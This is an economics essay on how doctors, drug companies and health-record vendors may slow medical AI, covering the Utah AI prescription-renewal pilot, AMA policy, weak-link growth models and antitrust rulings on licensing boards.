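The results also depend on who keeps the savings. Many radiologists work for hospitals or large companies, which may collect the income from an AI service. If radiologists benefit only from reports they still write, opposition in the example begins when AI can do 18% of reports alone, rather than 38%. Extra required reviews can then leave patients better off overall, but only when AI can do about 97% of reports or more, because without the reviews, doctors' resistance would keep AI use very low.

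The model holds fees fixed, so it may overstate how much doctors gain from assistive AI. Medicare's prices partly reflect how long a service takes, so a tool that halves reading time could eventually lower the fee and take the savings away from doctors. The model also assumes that doctors do not look ahead. Doctors who expect an assistive tool to compete with them later might resist it while it is still useful. However, the gap between actual and ideal use may narrow instead of widening if AI spreads fast enough to complex cases, where it can do less alone.

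### Radiologists, eye screening and Danish hospitals

Fooken and colleagues draw three predictions from the model:

1. Doctors who earn a fee for each review should oppose autonomous AI more than doctors on a salary or a fixed payment per case.
2. Where doctors earn such fees, insurers should require more human review than patients would choose, especially if doctors' organisations have a lot of influence over the insurer.
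3. Doctors' influence should favour assistive AI over autonomous AI, even when the autonomous kind would benefit patients.

American radiology fits the third prediction well. In a letter to the FDA in June 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America supported assistive AI but opposed letting AI interpret scans without a physician's confirmation. They objected even to software that would only identify normal scans and let those skip the radiologist. Medicare pays for the interpretation and written report, so their position closely matches whether a use of AI preserves the radiologist's fee. The mammography software that radiologists readily adopted also preserved it.

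However, the same line also separates lower risk from higher risk. The letter argued that AI's performance was uncertain and could vary from place to place. This concern was reasonable at the time, since researchers had shown in 2018 that software trained to detect pneumonia at some hospitals could do worse at others.

Medicare pays for an autonomous AI examination for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The first such system, which the FDA authorised in 2018, photographs the retina and issues a diagnosis without a doctor's review. Medicare's payment need not contradict the third prediction. Many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations, so an AI camera in a family doctor's office may mainly reach patients whom no eye specialist would have seen. If so, the loss of paid reviews, x, is small, and a positive result may even send the specialist a new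 patient.

Danish hospital doctors receive salaries based on their hours, so they lose no fee when AI reads a scan alone. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested an AI program on chest X-rays that radiologists had already read, from 1,529 patients at Danish public hospitals. The program could have cleared 28% of the normal X-rays on its own, or about 8% of all the X-rays, and it correctly flagged 99% of the abnormal ones. The choice of Denmark for such a study is only weak support for the first prediction, because the study did not measure how Danish radiologists would vote on a rule that let AI replace them, and people on salaries can also fear for their jobs. A better test would be to ask radiologists under different payment systems about the same program with the same error rate.

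Evidence on the second prediction is even thinner, because few autonomous systems have been on the market long enough for anyone to measure the value of required reviews. Rules that make doctors supervise nurses are an older parallel. Fooken and colleagues cite one study in which prices fell after states relaxed restrictions on nurse practitioners, and another that found no evidence of more deaths or complications when nurse anaesthetists no longer needed a doctor's supervision. These results suggest that some required supervision adds cost without adding much safety, although trained nurses are a poor proxy for a new kind of software.

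### Other reasons to insist on a doctor

Income is only one possible reason for wanting a doctor to check AI. If the software's error rate is unknown, review is a valuable precaution that patients might choose to pay for. The two motives can look identical at any one moment, but concern about performance should ease as good results accumulate, whereas in the model, opposition driven by income grows as the software improves.

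Liability could also make doctors cautious. The law tends to favour a doctor who follows the standard of care over one who departs from it on an AI's recommendation, so a doctor who ignores a correct recommendation is fairly safe from a lawsuit even if the patient is worse off. This can explain why doctors, even salaried ones, are slow to use assistive AI. It is a weaker explanation for why they would demand mandatory human review, because the doctor who signs the AI's report may be liable for its mistakes. If a developer accepted full liability and doctors still insisted on a paid review, liability would be unlikely to be their main reason.

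Doctors also do not always use AI's advice well. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that showing them an AI's predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they did not allow for the fact that they and the AI were often relying on the same features of the image. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI help. This could explain disappointment with assistive AI, but it also weakens the case for requiring human review, because a reviewer who misjudges when to overrule the software can make a correct answer wrong.

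### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting Doctronic's AI chatbot renew prescriptions. State and federal laws reserve prescribing to licensed professionals, so the state used a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which a regulator waives some rules for a limited time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the trial the country's first state-approved programme to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a term of 12 months.

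ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a renewal works:

1. The patient visits a special website and confirms their identity.
2. The chatbot asks about the prescription and the patient's medical history.
3. It checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription.
4. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription and sends it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic's own telehealth service.

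The chatbot can only renew prescriptions written by a licensed professional, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited the programme to 191 common drugs, including birth control and psychiatric medicines. In the first phase, human doctors review every renewal. The state plans to reduce this oversight in stages if the results are good enough. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

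Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the Utah Medical Licensing Board, said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. Eleven of the board's 14 members then signed a letter urging the state to have the programme "immediately suspended" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) dates the letter to 20 April, though ABC News puts it in March. The state replied on 21 April, and Medical Economics (2026) reported in May that it had kept the programme running.

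It is unclear whether the board was protecting doctors' income. American doctors usually receive no separate fee for approving a refill between visits, and the programme's stated aims include reducing their workload. Under the model, doctors should therefore welcome the help. But a doctor who requires a visit before renewing a prescription earns a fee for that visit, and Doctronic sends the harder cases to its own doctors, so local practices could lose patients. Doctronic has a financial interest too, since a service that sells convenience has a reason to approve refills. The board also offered to work with the state on safe uses of AI, which suggests that evidence could change its mind. The board's complaint that nobody consulted it is fair whatever its motives, because the decision was partly medical.

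The FDA's role is unclear. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and the executives would not say whether they had sought its permission. Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. So the programme could expand without any federal safety review of the software.

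In the state's first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reports. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations in 91% of cases at first and 97% after a second review. If those rates apply to the recommended renewals, then out of 1,000 requests the AI would have renewed 720, the first doctor would have objected to about 65 of those, and about 22 objections would have remained after the second review. Because the second review eliminated two thirds of the initial disagreements, some may have come from the first doctor's error or from ordinary differences of opinion.

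Yesil points out that agreement measures whether the software followed the protocol, not whether patients avoided harm. Even 3,000 renewals without a serious injury would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one in 1,000. The harm from refusing renewals also needs measuring. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that people's failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers every reason for missing a dose, including cost and side effects, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. To address both the board's fear and the company's claim, the state could assign patients at random to AI or ordinary renewals and count missed medicines and injuries.

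Utah has not waited for such a trial. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of them, from Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals by using AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Their interest fits the version of the model in which the organisation, rather than its doctors, keeps the savings.

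### Can an AI hold a medical licence?

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the principle that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI has enormous potential but "cannot replace physician judgment". The new policy also covers insurers' use of AI to decide whether to pay for treatment. The AMA opposes using such systems in place of a doctor's review, and wants insurers to disclose the logic and data behind each refusal. On this issue, doctors' financial interests often align with patients' interests, since a refused claim can hurt both.

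In August the AMA released a framework with the Digital Medicine Society. Whyte said that "physicians have to be in the loop" (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In October, five other doctors' organisations, including those for surgeons and paediatricians, joined the AMA in the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that the software assists somebody.

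The AMA's later statements are in tension. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the association published a framework that same month requiring AI agents to earn clinical authority through evidence. An AI developer could work with that requirement because it may be possible to meet. But the policy that the AMA describes in "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI" rules out a licence whatever the evidence. The two positions may be compatible in practice, since the retinal examination makes diagnoses as a medical device without holding a licence. The AMA has also called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. If the association accepted autonomous devices that passed such a review, its opposition to licensing them would matter less, but its June policy suggests that it would not accept them.

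Some doctors disagree with the AMA. In an opinion article that August in the AMA's own journal, *JAMA*, the oncologist and former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors argued that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing diagnostic tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Owens reports that they predicted superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030. They also warned that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse, and that reliance on AI erodes doctors' skills. Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which is "an art".

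In reply, Whyte does not dispute that AI performs better on these tasks. If a task can be separated enough from the art of medicine for AI to do it well, the reply arguably supports letting AI do it. The reply is more persuasive for patients whose problem nobody has yet defined, such as someone who arrives at an emergency room with chest pain. The skills argument weakens both sides' cases, because doctors who lose the ability to diagnose without AI become poor at both reviewing its work and taking over when it fails.

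In a discussion paper issued the same week, the FDA considered evaluating generative AI devices somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar point about Utah, saying that AI prescribers should meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. The comparison is useful but imperfect. A regulator can test a program on 10,000 cases before it treats anyone, which is impossible with a medical student. But a flaw in a popular program would affect far more patients at once than one doctor's bad habit, and an update could introduce a new flaw after testing.

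Some legislators are trying to open medical care to autonomous AI, while others are restricting it. ABC News reports that bills in Iowa, Idaho and other states would license AI medical services, and that Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI as Utah did. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA cleared it. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Licensing could make autonomous AI more accountable if it required insurance, error reporting and a shutdown when a regulator found a fault. It could also become a new barrier if practising doctors wrote the conditions.

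### Health-record vendors

Even with every legal permission, an AI tool depends on the vendors of hospital record software for access. The largest American vendor, Epic, supplies roughly four in ten of the country's general hospitals. It announced its own AI note-taking tool in August 2025, so it now competes with start-ups that depend on its software. The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law of 2016, forbids vendors to block the flow of health information, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but allows exceptions for privacy and security. Particle Health, a company that moves medical records between organisations, sued Epic in 2024, alleging that Epic had cut off customers to protect a monopoly. Epic said it was protecting patients from companies that obtained records under false pretences. In 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed. As with bank data, a vendor may have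 both a good privacy reason and a commercial motive for refusing access. A vendor could also charge enough for access to take most of the savings from assistive AI, which would leave doctors with less reason to support it.

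## How much resistance would reduce the benefits of AI-driven science

Americans waited more than four years longer than Europeans for copies of Humira, and South Carolina still bans the kind of online eye test that Visibly offers in 35 states. Cases like these show that incumbents can hold back particular products. They don't show that resistance would take away much of what AI could do for medicine as a whole, since a few delayed products might hardly matter. That larger claim rests on four premises:

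1. AI will produce many more useful discoveries.
2. People benefit from those discoveries only after they pass the gates.
3. Incumbents can slow the gates, and will.
4. Nothing offsets the delay.

Each premise is true of some products. The argument needs all four to be true of the same product, which happens less often.

### Will AI produce many more useful discoveries?

AI speeds up the early steps of drug design. The AI company Anthropic asked its Claude models to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing them used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of the designs worked. A binder is still far from being a drug, because it may never reach the right tissue, or it may attach to the right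 protein and do nothing for the disease.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the AI-discovered drugs that had finished early trials in people. Of 24 that completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, whereas drugs in general pass this phase perhaps half the time. Only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works. That is close to the normal rate, but with only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. These results fit the idea that AI is good at designing molecules with good drug-like properties but no better than people at choosing biological targets for them, although the companies may have started with easy targets. If the Phase 1 rate holds and nothing else improves, the same number of candidates would yield about 75% more approved drugs.

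The biotechnology company Insilico used AI both to choose a protein called TNIK as a drug target and to design rentosertib, which blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), patients on the highest dose in a Phase 2a trial could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so luck may explain part of the difference. In July 2026 Insilico announced the start of a larger Phase 3 trial.

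Scientists who use AI mostly say it makes them faster. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 of them, who said they saved nearly seven hours a week on average. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of the academic ChatGPT users it surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Those respondents had chosen to enrol in a ChatGPT plan, and the study came from OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker.

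But saving scientists time does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted keen AI users. Still, a growing backlog is what one would expect if AI had sped up the early stages of research more than the later ones.

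### Which discoveries have to pass a gate?

Mathematicians can use a new proof as soon as it appears, without a regulator's approval. Much research software also reaches its users directly, as do programs that schedule staff or handle a hospital's paperwork. The health economist David Cutler and three co-authors estimated that AI could cut American health costs by 5% to 10%, or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues (2024) note in *Introduction to "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence"* that part of this saving would come from more efficient administration, which mostly does not require FDA approval.

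New drugs and autonomous diagnostic tools do need regulatory approval, but approval alone does not get them to patients. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of insurance claims for AI devices. The FDA had cleared more than 500 devices, but only two had more than 10,000 paid claims in four years, those for coronary artery disease and diabetic retinopathy. Claims data exclude tools that hospitals buy from their own budgets, so actual use was probably higher.

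Some products that fail to win payment don't deserve it. Jain and colleagues cite another study that found almost half of the authorised tools had no clinical validation, and they warn that AI could raise the cost of care without improving it. They blame the slow uptake mainly on poor evaluation and on payment systems that don't suit software. Both problems would exist without opposition from incumbents, though that opposition could make them worse.

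### How a slow stage limits a fast one

When a product does have to pass a gate, a simple model shows how much a slow one can matter. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) treated AI as a continuation of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. They found that the tasks not yet automated can hold back growth, but that growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back growth *weak links*. Every task is essential, so an unlimited supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

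Take a version with two equally weighted stages: discovery, at speed x, and testing and entry, at speed z. Overall output is

Y = (½x^r + ½z^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one stage can make up for less of the other. Below 1, the stages are weak links. If σ is ½, then r is −1, and the formula becomes the harmonic mean:

Y = 2xz / (x + z).

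With both stages at speed 1, output is 1. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, output rises to 1.82. If discovery becomes infinitely fast, output reaches only 2.

The formula also shows that obstruction matters more once discovery is fast. If incumbents slow testing and entry by 20% while discovery is still at speed 1, output falls from 1 to 0.89, a loss of 11%. If discovery is infinitely fast, the same obstruction reduces output from 2 to 1.6, a loss of 20%. The absolute loss is more than three times as large, because testing and entry now account for all of the delay instead of part of it.

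Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models how physical work similarly limits the gains within research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that if AI did all the non-physical work, output would grow 15 to 16 times in some computational fields, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science. Researchers in those three sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. With AI's present abilities and widespread use, the estimates are 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry. These figures are modelled rather than measured, and they exclude the years of clinical trials that follow research.

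Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Required human review could therefore delay that acceleration, because the review stays at human speed however good the AI becomes. Jones also warns that damage to a single link can be very costly, for example if someone used AI to hack the financial system. That is a reason to keep the reviews that catch serious dangers.

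A protected step limits total output more when it makes up a larger share of the work. If a share s stays at its old speed and everything else becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic formula implies that output can grow by a factor of at most 1/s. That limit is 2 if half of the work is protected and 10 if a tenth is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, uses similar reasoning to play down regulation as an obstacle. They argue that even if rules prevented the automation of large parts of the economy, automating the rest would still bring massive gains for a time.

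The limit is also very sensitive to σ. With half the work protected, the largest possible gain is a factor of 1.26 if σ is 0.25, 2 if it is 0.5 and 16 if it is 0.8. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, how easily capital can replace labour across the economy. Nobody has a comparable figure for discovery and approval in medicine. These may substitute for each other more easily than the harmonic formula implies, since better-designed drugs would fail less often in trials, so each trial would yield more.

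Economists' forecasts differ widely for similar reasons. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes mathematically infinite around 2060. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) sides with the slower view. The economists Anton Korinek and Philip Trammell, among others, have explored how AI could cause explosive growth by automating research as well as production. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

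### Why a delay costs more when progress is faster

A gate can also let through as many products each year as before, but later. If the value of the best available technology grows at a rate g, and users get everything d years late, they have a fraction e^(−gd) of the value they would have had without the delay. The table gives the share they lose.

| Delay | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 5% a year | Growth of 10% a year |
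|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 years | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 5 years | 10% | 22% | 39% |

A five-year-old phone is a worse substitute for a new one than a five-year-old kettle is for a new kettle, because phones improve faster. If AI made medicine improve as fast as electronics, a delay that people barely notice today would deprive patients of larger improvements, even if the delay got no longer.

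A constant delay makes people poorer than they could have been, but it does not cancel the gain from faster progress. Suppose one country's technology improves by 2% a year and reaches people at once, while another's suddenly starts improving by 10% a year but reaches people five years late. The second country overtakes the first after about six years and keeps pulling ahead. Resistance does more lasting damage if it lowers the growth rate itself, for instance by making research less profitable. Cutting growth from 10% to 8% leaves people only 10% worse off after five years, but 33% worse off after twenty.

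This calculation should include only the years that resistance adds. If a trial needs three years to show whether a drug works, those years don't count, and removing them could expose people to a harmful drug.

### A higher price and a missing treatment are different losses

The loss from a delay also depends on what people can use in the meantime, which the formula leaves out. In the earlier drug example, a year without copies costs buyers $700 million, but most of that is a transfer to the incumbent, because most patients still get the drug. The loss of health falls on patients who cannot afford the old price.

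By contrast, the test that finds pancreatic cancer two years early has no good substitute. If it could save 2,000 people a year, delaying it by a year would result in about 2,000 more deaths, even if the laboratories that opposed it were protecting only $20 million of profit. The amount of money an incumbent stands to lose is therefore a poor measure of the harm its resistance can do.

Delayed generics can still cancel the benefit of AI for some patients. The hypothetical timeline below counts years from the start of research and assumes a drug has 12 years on the market before a generic arrives, unless the incumbent obtains more time.

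| | Discovery complete | Original drug approved | Generic arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Year 6 | Year 13 | Year 25 |
| AI saves two years | Year 4 | Year 11 | Year 23 |
| AI saves two years, generic comes two years late | Year 4 | Year 11 | Year 25 |

Well-insured patients get the drug two years sooner in both AI cases, but patients who have to wait for the generic gain nothing in the last one. Two years of added delay is plausible. FTC staff found that settlements with payments kept generics out nearly 17 months longer than other settlements, and AbbVie's own forecasts suggest a longer delay for Humira.

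### How much of the wait comes from incumbents?

Resistance would probably do very little to reduce the benefits of AI for a drug like rentosertib. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years later. The company usually takes 9 to 18 months to find a drug candidate. After that, its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if AI had eliminated an 18-month search, the drug would arrive only about 14% sooner.

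The four years from the first Phase 3 patient to the hoped-for approval break down roughly as follows:

- 26 months to enrol 320 patients
- 13 months to treat the last of them for a year and analyse the results
- 3 months to prepare the application
- 6 months for the regulator's review

Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics, so each has to find just one suitable patient every four months. Recruiting twice as fast would save 13 months, while abolishing the regulator's review would save six. The regulator also affects the timeline through its standards, which determine how long the trial has to be. But competitors have few obvious opportunities to interfere with any of these steps.

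With generic drugs, by contrast, the scientific work is modest, and most of the wait comes from patents and patent disputes. A breakthrough drug may therefore meet little resistance before approval and a great deal when the first generics are due, after patients are already using it. AI that replaces a professional probably falls between new drugs and generics. Its developer has to collect evidence, get the system paid for and fit it into a hospital's routine, and may also face opposition from the doctors whose fees it threatens.

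Established drug companies also have reasons to welcome AI discoveries. The trade publication R&D World lists Amgen and Moderna among the early users of Claude Science, Anthropic's research tool. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis signed research deals with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company related to Google DeepMind. A company that owns a new drug wants it to get through trials and regulatory review quickly, and has the lawyers, trial sites and experience to speed that up.

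However, companies can also buy a competing drug to stop its development. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that buyers of drug projects were less likely to continue those that overlapped with their own products. It estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were attempts to stop a future competitor. If AI companies sell at similar rates and to similar buyers, this would be a real loss, but most of their drugs would still go ahead.

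In hospitals, poor management may be a bigger obstacle than doctors' self-interest. Sahni, Stein, Zemmel and Cutler, who made the 5% to 10% estimate, point to management barriers within organisations and across the industry, and argue against blaming the way doctors are paid. Agrawal and colleagues summarise three rival explanations from the same book. Dranove and Garthwaite emphasise the incentives of doctors, "the very individuals whose success it threatens". Mullainathan and Obermeyer point to the difficulty of getting clinical data, which even academics at hospital-affiliated universities often cannot use. Stern points to unclear rules and to software updates that regulators struggle to handle.

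A team from Duke University's health system, which had put more than 15 AI tools into use, gave a more mundane reason in the same book: most such tools do not make money for the hospital. A manager who ignores a tool for that reason is not defending a monopoly. But the explanations are hard to separate, because senior doctors run many hospital departments, and a redesign that seems to have stalled for lack of time may have stalled because the staff disliked it. A useful test would compare AI tools that threaten someone's fees with tools that don't, in the same hospitals. If both spread equally slowly, management is the more likely cause.

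The sums of money also suggest that known kinds of obstruction are only part of the problem. Even Feldman's highest estimate of what reverse payments cost, $37.1 billion a year, is small beside the hundreds of billions that Sahni and colleagues think AI could save. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an actual loss and the second a potential gain. But ending reverse payments would not deliver most of AI's possible savings in health care.

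Safety also accounts for some of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI in high-risk fields lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They criticise both those who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They see bottlenecks as problems to work on, whatever the cause. For example, they agree with the objection that new drugs are slow because of clinical trials, not discovery, and ask how trials could become faster.

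### What could offset the delay?

AI could make it cheaper to challenge patents. At roughly $3 million a patent, a generic maker that faces 20 patents would pay $60 million to challenge them. If a copy of a minor drug would earn $40 million, after allowing for the chance of defeat, nobody will challenge the patents, but somebody might if AI cut the cost to $30 million. The effect would probably be largest for drugs with modest sales. For a drug like Humira, rivals were deterred mainly by the risk of losing in court and owing damages, rather than by legal fees, and AI does not speed up judges' decisions. Incumbents can also use AI to write more patents.

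Competition between countries may help new drugs more than generics. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico would skip one stage of testing and go straight to Phase 3 in China, while planning a separate Phase 2b/3 study in the United States. If China approves the drug first and it works, American patients will have a strong reason to press the FDA, and the FDA will have evidence to examine. Success abroad is much less useful against an American patent, as the long American wait for copies of Humira showed.

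A larger breakthrough can weaken resistance, as in Comin and Hobijn's model. Patients with no other treatment also have strong reason to organise, as AIDS activists did. But many small improvements can together bring as much benefit as one cure, and each attracts too little attention for the public to defend it.

AI could also shorten the testing itself. If it found trial patients sooner, or if computer simulations could safely replace some experiments, it might save more months than an incumbent's resistance adds. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are still limited to certain experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. AI also can't shorten the year of treatment in a 52-week trial unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts how patients will do.

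### What nobody has measured

Any overall estimate is very uncertain, if only because growth forecasts differ so widely. If growth is 2.5% a year, the slower of Jones and Tonetti's forecasts for 2075, a two-year delay would leave users with technology worth about 5% less than the best available. At Bayesian Investor's 30%, it would be worth 45% less. Both growth rates are for the whole economy, and medicine could improve faster or slower.

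The length of the delay is also unknown. Researchers have estimated how long reverse payments keep generics out, but nobody has good figures for how long incumbents delay new AI diagnostics or drugs. Public records rarely distinguish time a regulator needed from delay caused by a competitor's campaign. The number of AI-discovered drugs that will succeed in Phase 3 is unclear too, so no one can say how many useful products there will be to delay.

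Projects that never start are the hardest to count. A company might have a test that would take $50 million to develop and could earn $100 million if it reached the market. The company would develop the test if it had a 60% chance of reaching the market, but not if the chance were 40%. If the company expects opposition to lower the chance to 40%, it never builds the test or applies to the FDA, so nobody records a delay. Patients lose all of the test's value instead of a few years of it.

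## Policies that change who decides and how

A company that expects opposition may never develop its product. Governments could improve the product's chance of reaching the market by taking decisions away from the company's competitors, or by changing how quickly regulators decide and how much evidence they require. But a policy that delays fewer good products may also let through more harmful ones.

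### Taking decisions away from competitors

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices. State law reserves six of the board's eight seats for practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the non-dentists to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime, though the law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board also suggested that shopping malls consider evicting whitening kiosks, and the non-dentists stopped offering the service.

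The FTC charged the board with unfair competition in 2010. The commission rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that the procedure was safe without a dentist. The board's main defence was that it was a state agency. The Supreme Court had held in 1943, in a case about Californian raisin prices, that federal antitrust law does not apply to a state's own decisions to restrict competition.

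In February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Under the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a board that practising members of the profession control has this immunity only if the state has clearly chosen to limit competition and actively supervises how the board does so. The supervisor must:

- review the substance of the board's decision as well as the procedure;
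- have the power to veto or change it;
- actually make a decision, since the mere possibility of review is not enough;
- not be active in the market.

If a medical board ordered an AI skin-cancer checker to shut down, it would keep its antitrust immunity only if an official with no medical practice examined the reasons for the order and approved it. This rule applies whatever the board members' motives. The Court did not accuse the dentists of bad faith, but reasoned that professionals can confuse their own interests with the public's without noticing.

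The ruling led boards to seek legal advice. The California Board of Occupational Therapy's *Agenda Item 20* (2016), for example, included an opinion on active supervision from the state's attorney general and guidance from FTC staff. Georgia gave its governor power to review boards' decisions in 2016, and Mississippi created a commission to do so in 2017. The ruling also helped at least one entrant to the medical market, the telemedicine company Teladoc. In 2015 the Texas Medical Board tried to require doctors to see new patients in person before prescribing by phone or video. Teladoc sued under antitrust law, and a federal judge blocked the rule. The judge later refused to dismiss the case, because Texas did not actively supervise the board. The legislature dropped the requirement in 2017.

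A state legislature can still restrict competition by statute. South Carolina's legislature banned online eye tests this way, so the dental ruling would not have helped Opternative.

In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the ruling could deprive boards of their expertise. States have put practitioners on medical and dental boards since the nineteenth century because outsiders know little about the work. Alito wrote that accountants on a dental board would be less likely to put dentists' interests first, but would also regulate dentistry less sensibly. He also called the Court's test for capture crude. The test doesn't specify, for example, how many practitioners amount to control, or whether a dentist who stops practising during a short term on the board still counts as a practitioner.

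Losing expertise is a real drawback. An official who knows no medicine may approve whatever the board proposes, or may overrule a warning that only a doctor would have thought of. Utah has gone far in reducing doctors' role, with no doctor among the five specialists who oversee its AI prescription programme. It is safer for professionals to give their advice in public and for people with no financial stake to decide. The FDA already uses outside experts in this way, through advisory committees whose votes do not bind it. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has had equal numbers of lay members and doctors since 2009.

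Federal regulations can also protect incumbents. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to look for rules that restrict competition. The order gave agency heads 70 days to send a list to the FTC chairman and the attorney general, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). That September, FTC chairman Ferguson (2025) recommended deleting or changing more than 125 regulations. The FTC cannot make these changes itself, and Mondaq's *Navigating antitrust deregulation* explains that the order only requires the White House budget office to consult on the recommendations and decide which to put on its agenda. King & Spalding's *Antitrust Agencies Target Over 125 Federal Regulations for Potential Rollback* (2025) reports that the full list had not been published a month later. It is therefore hard to say what the review has achieved.

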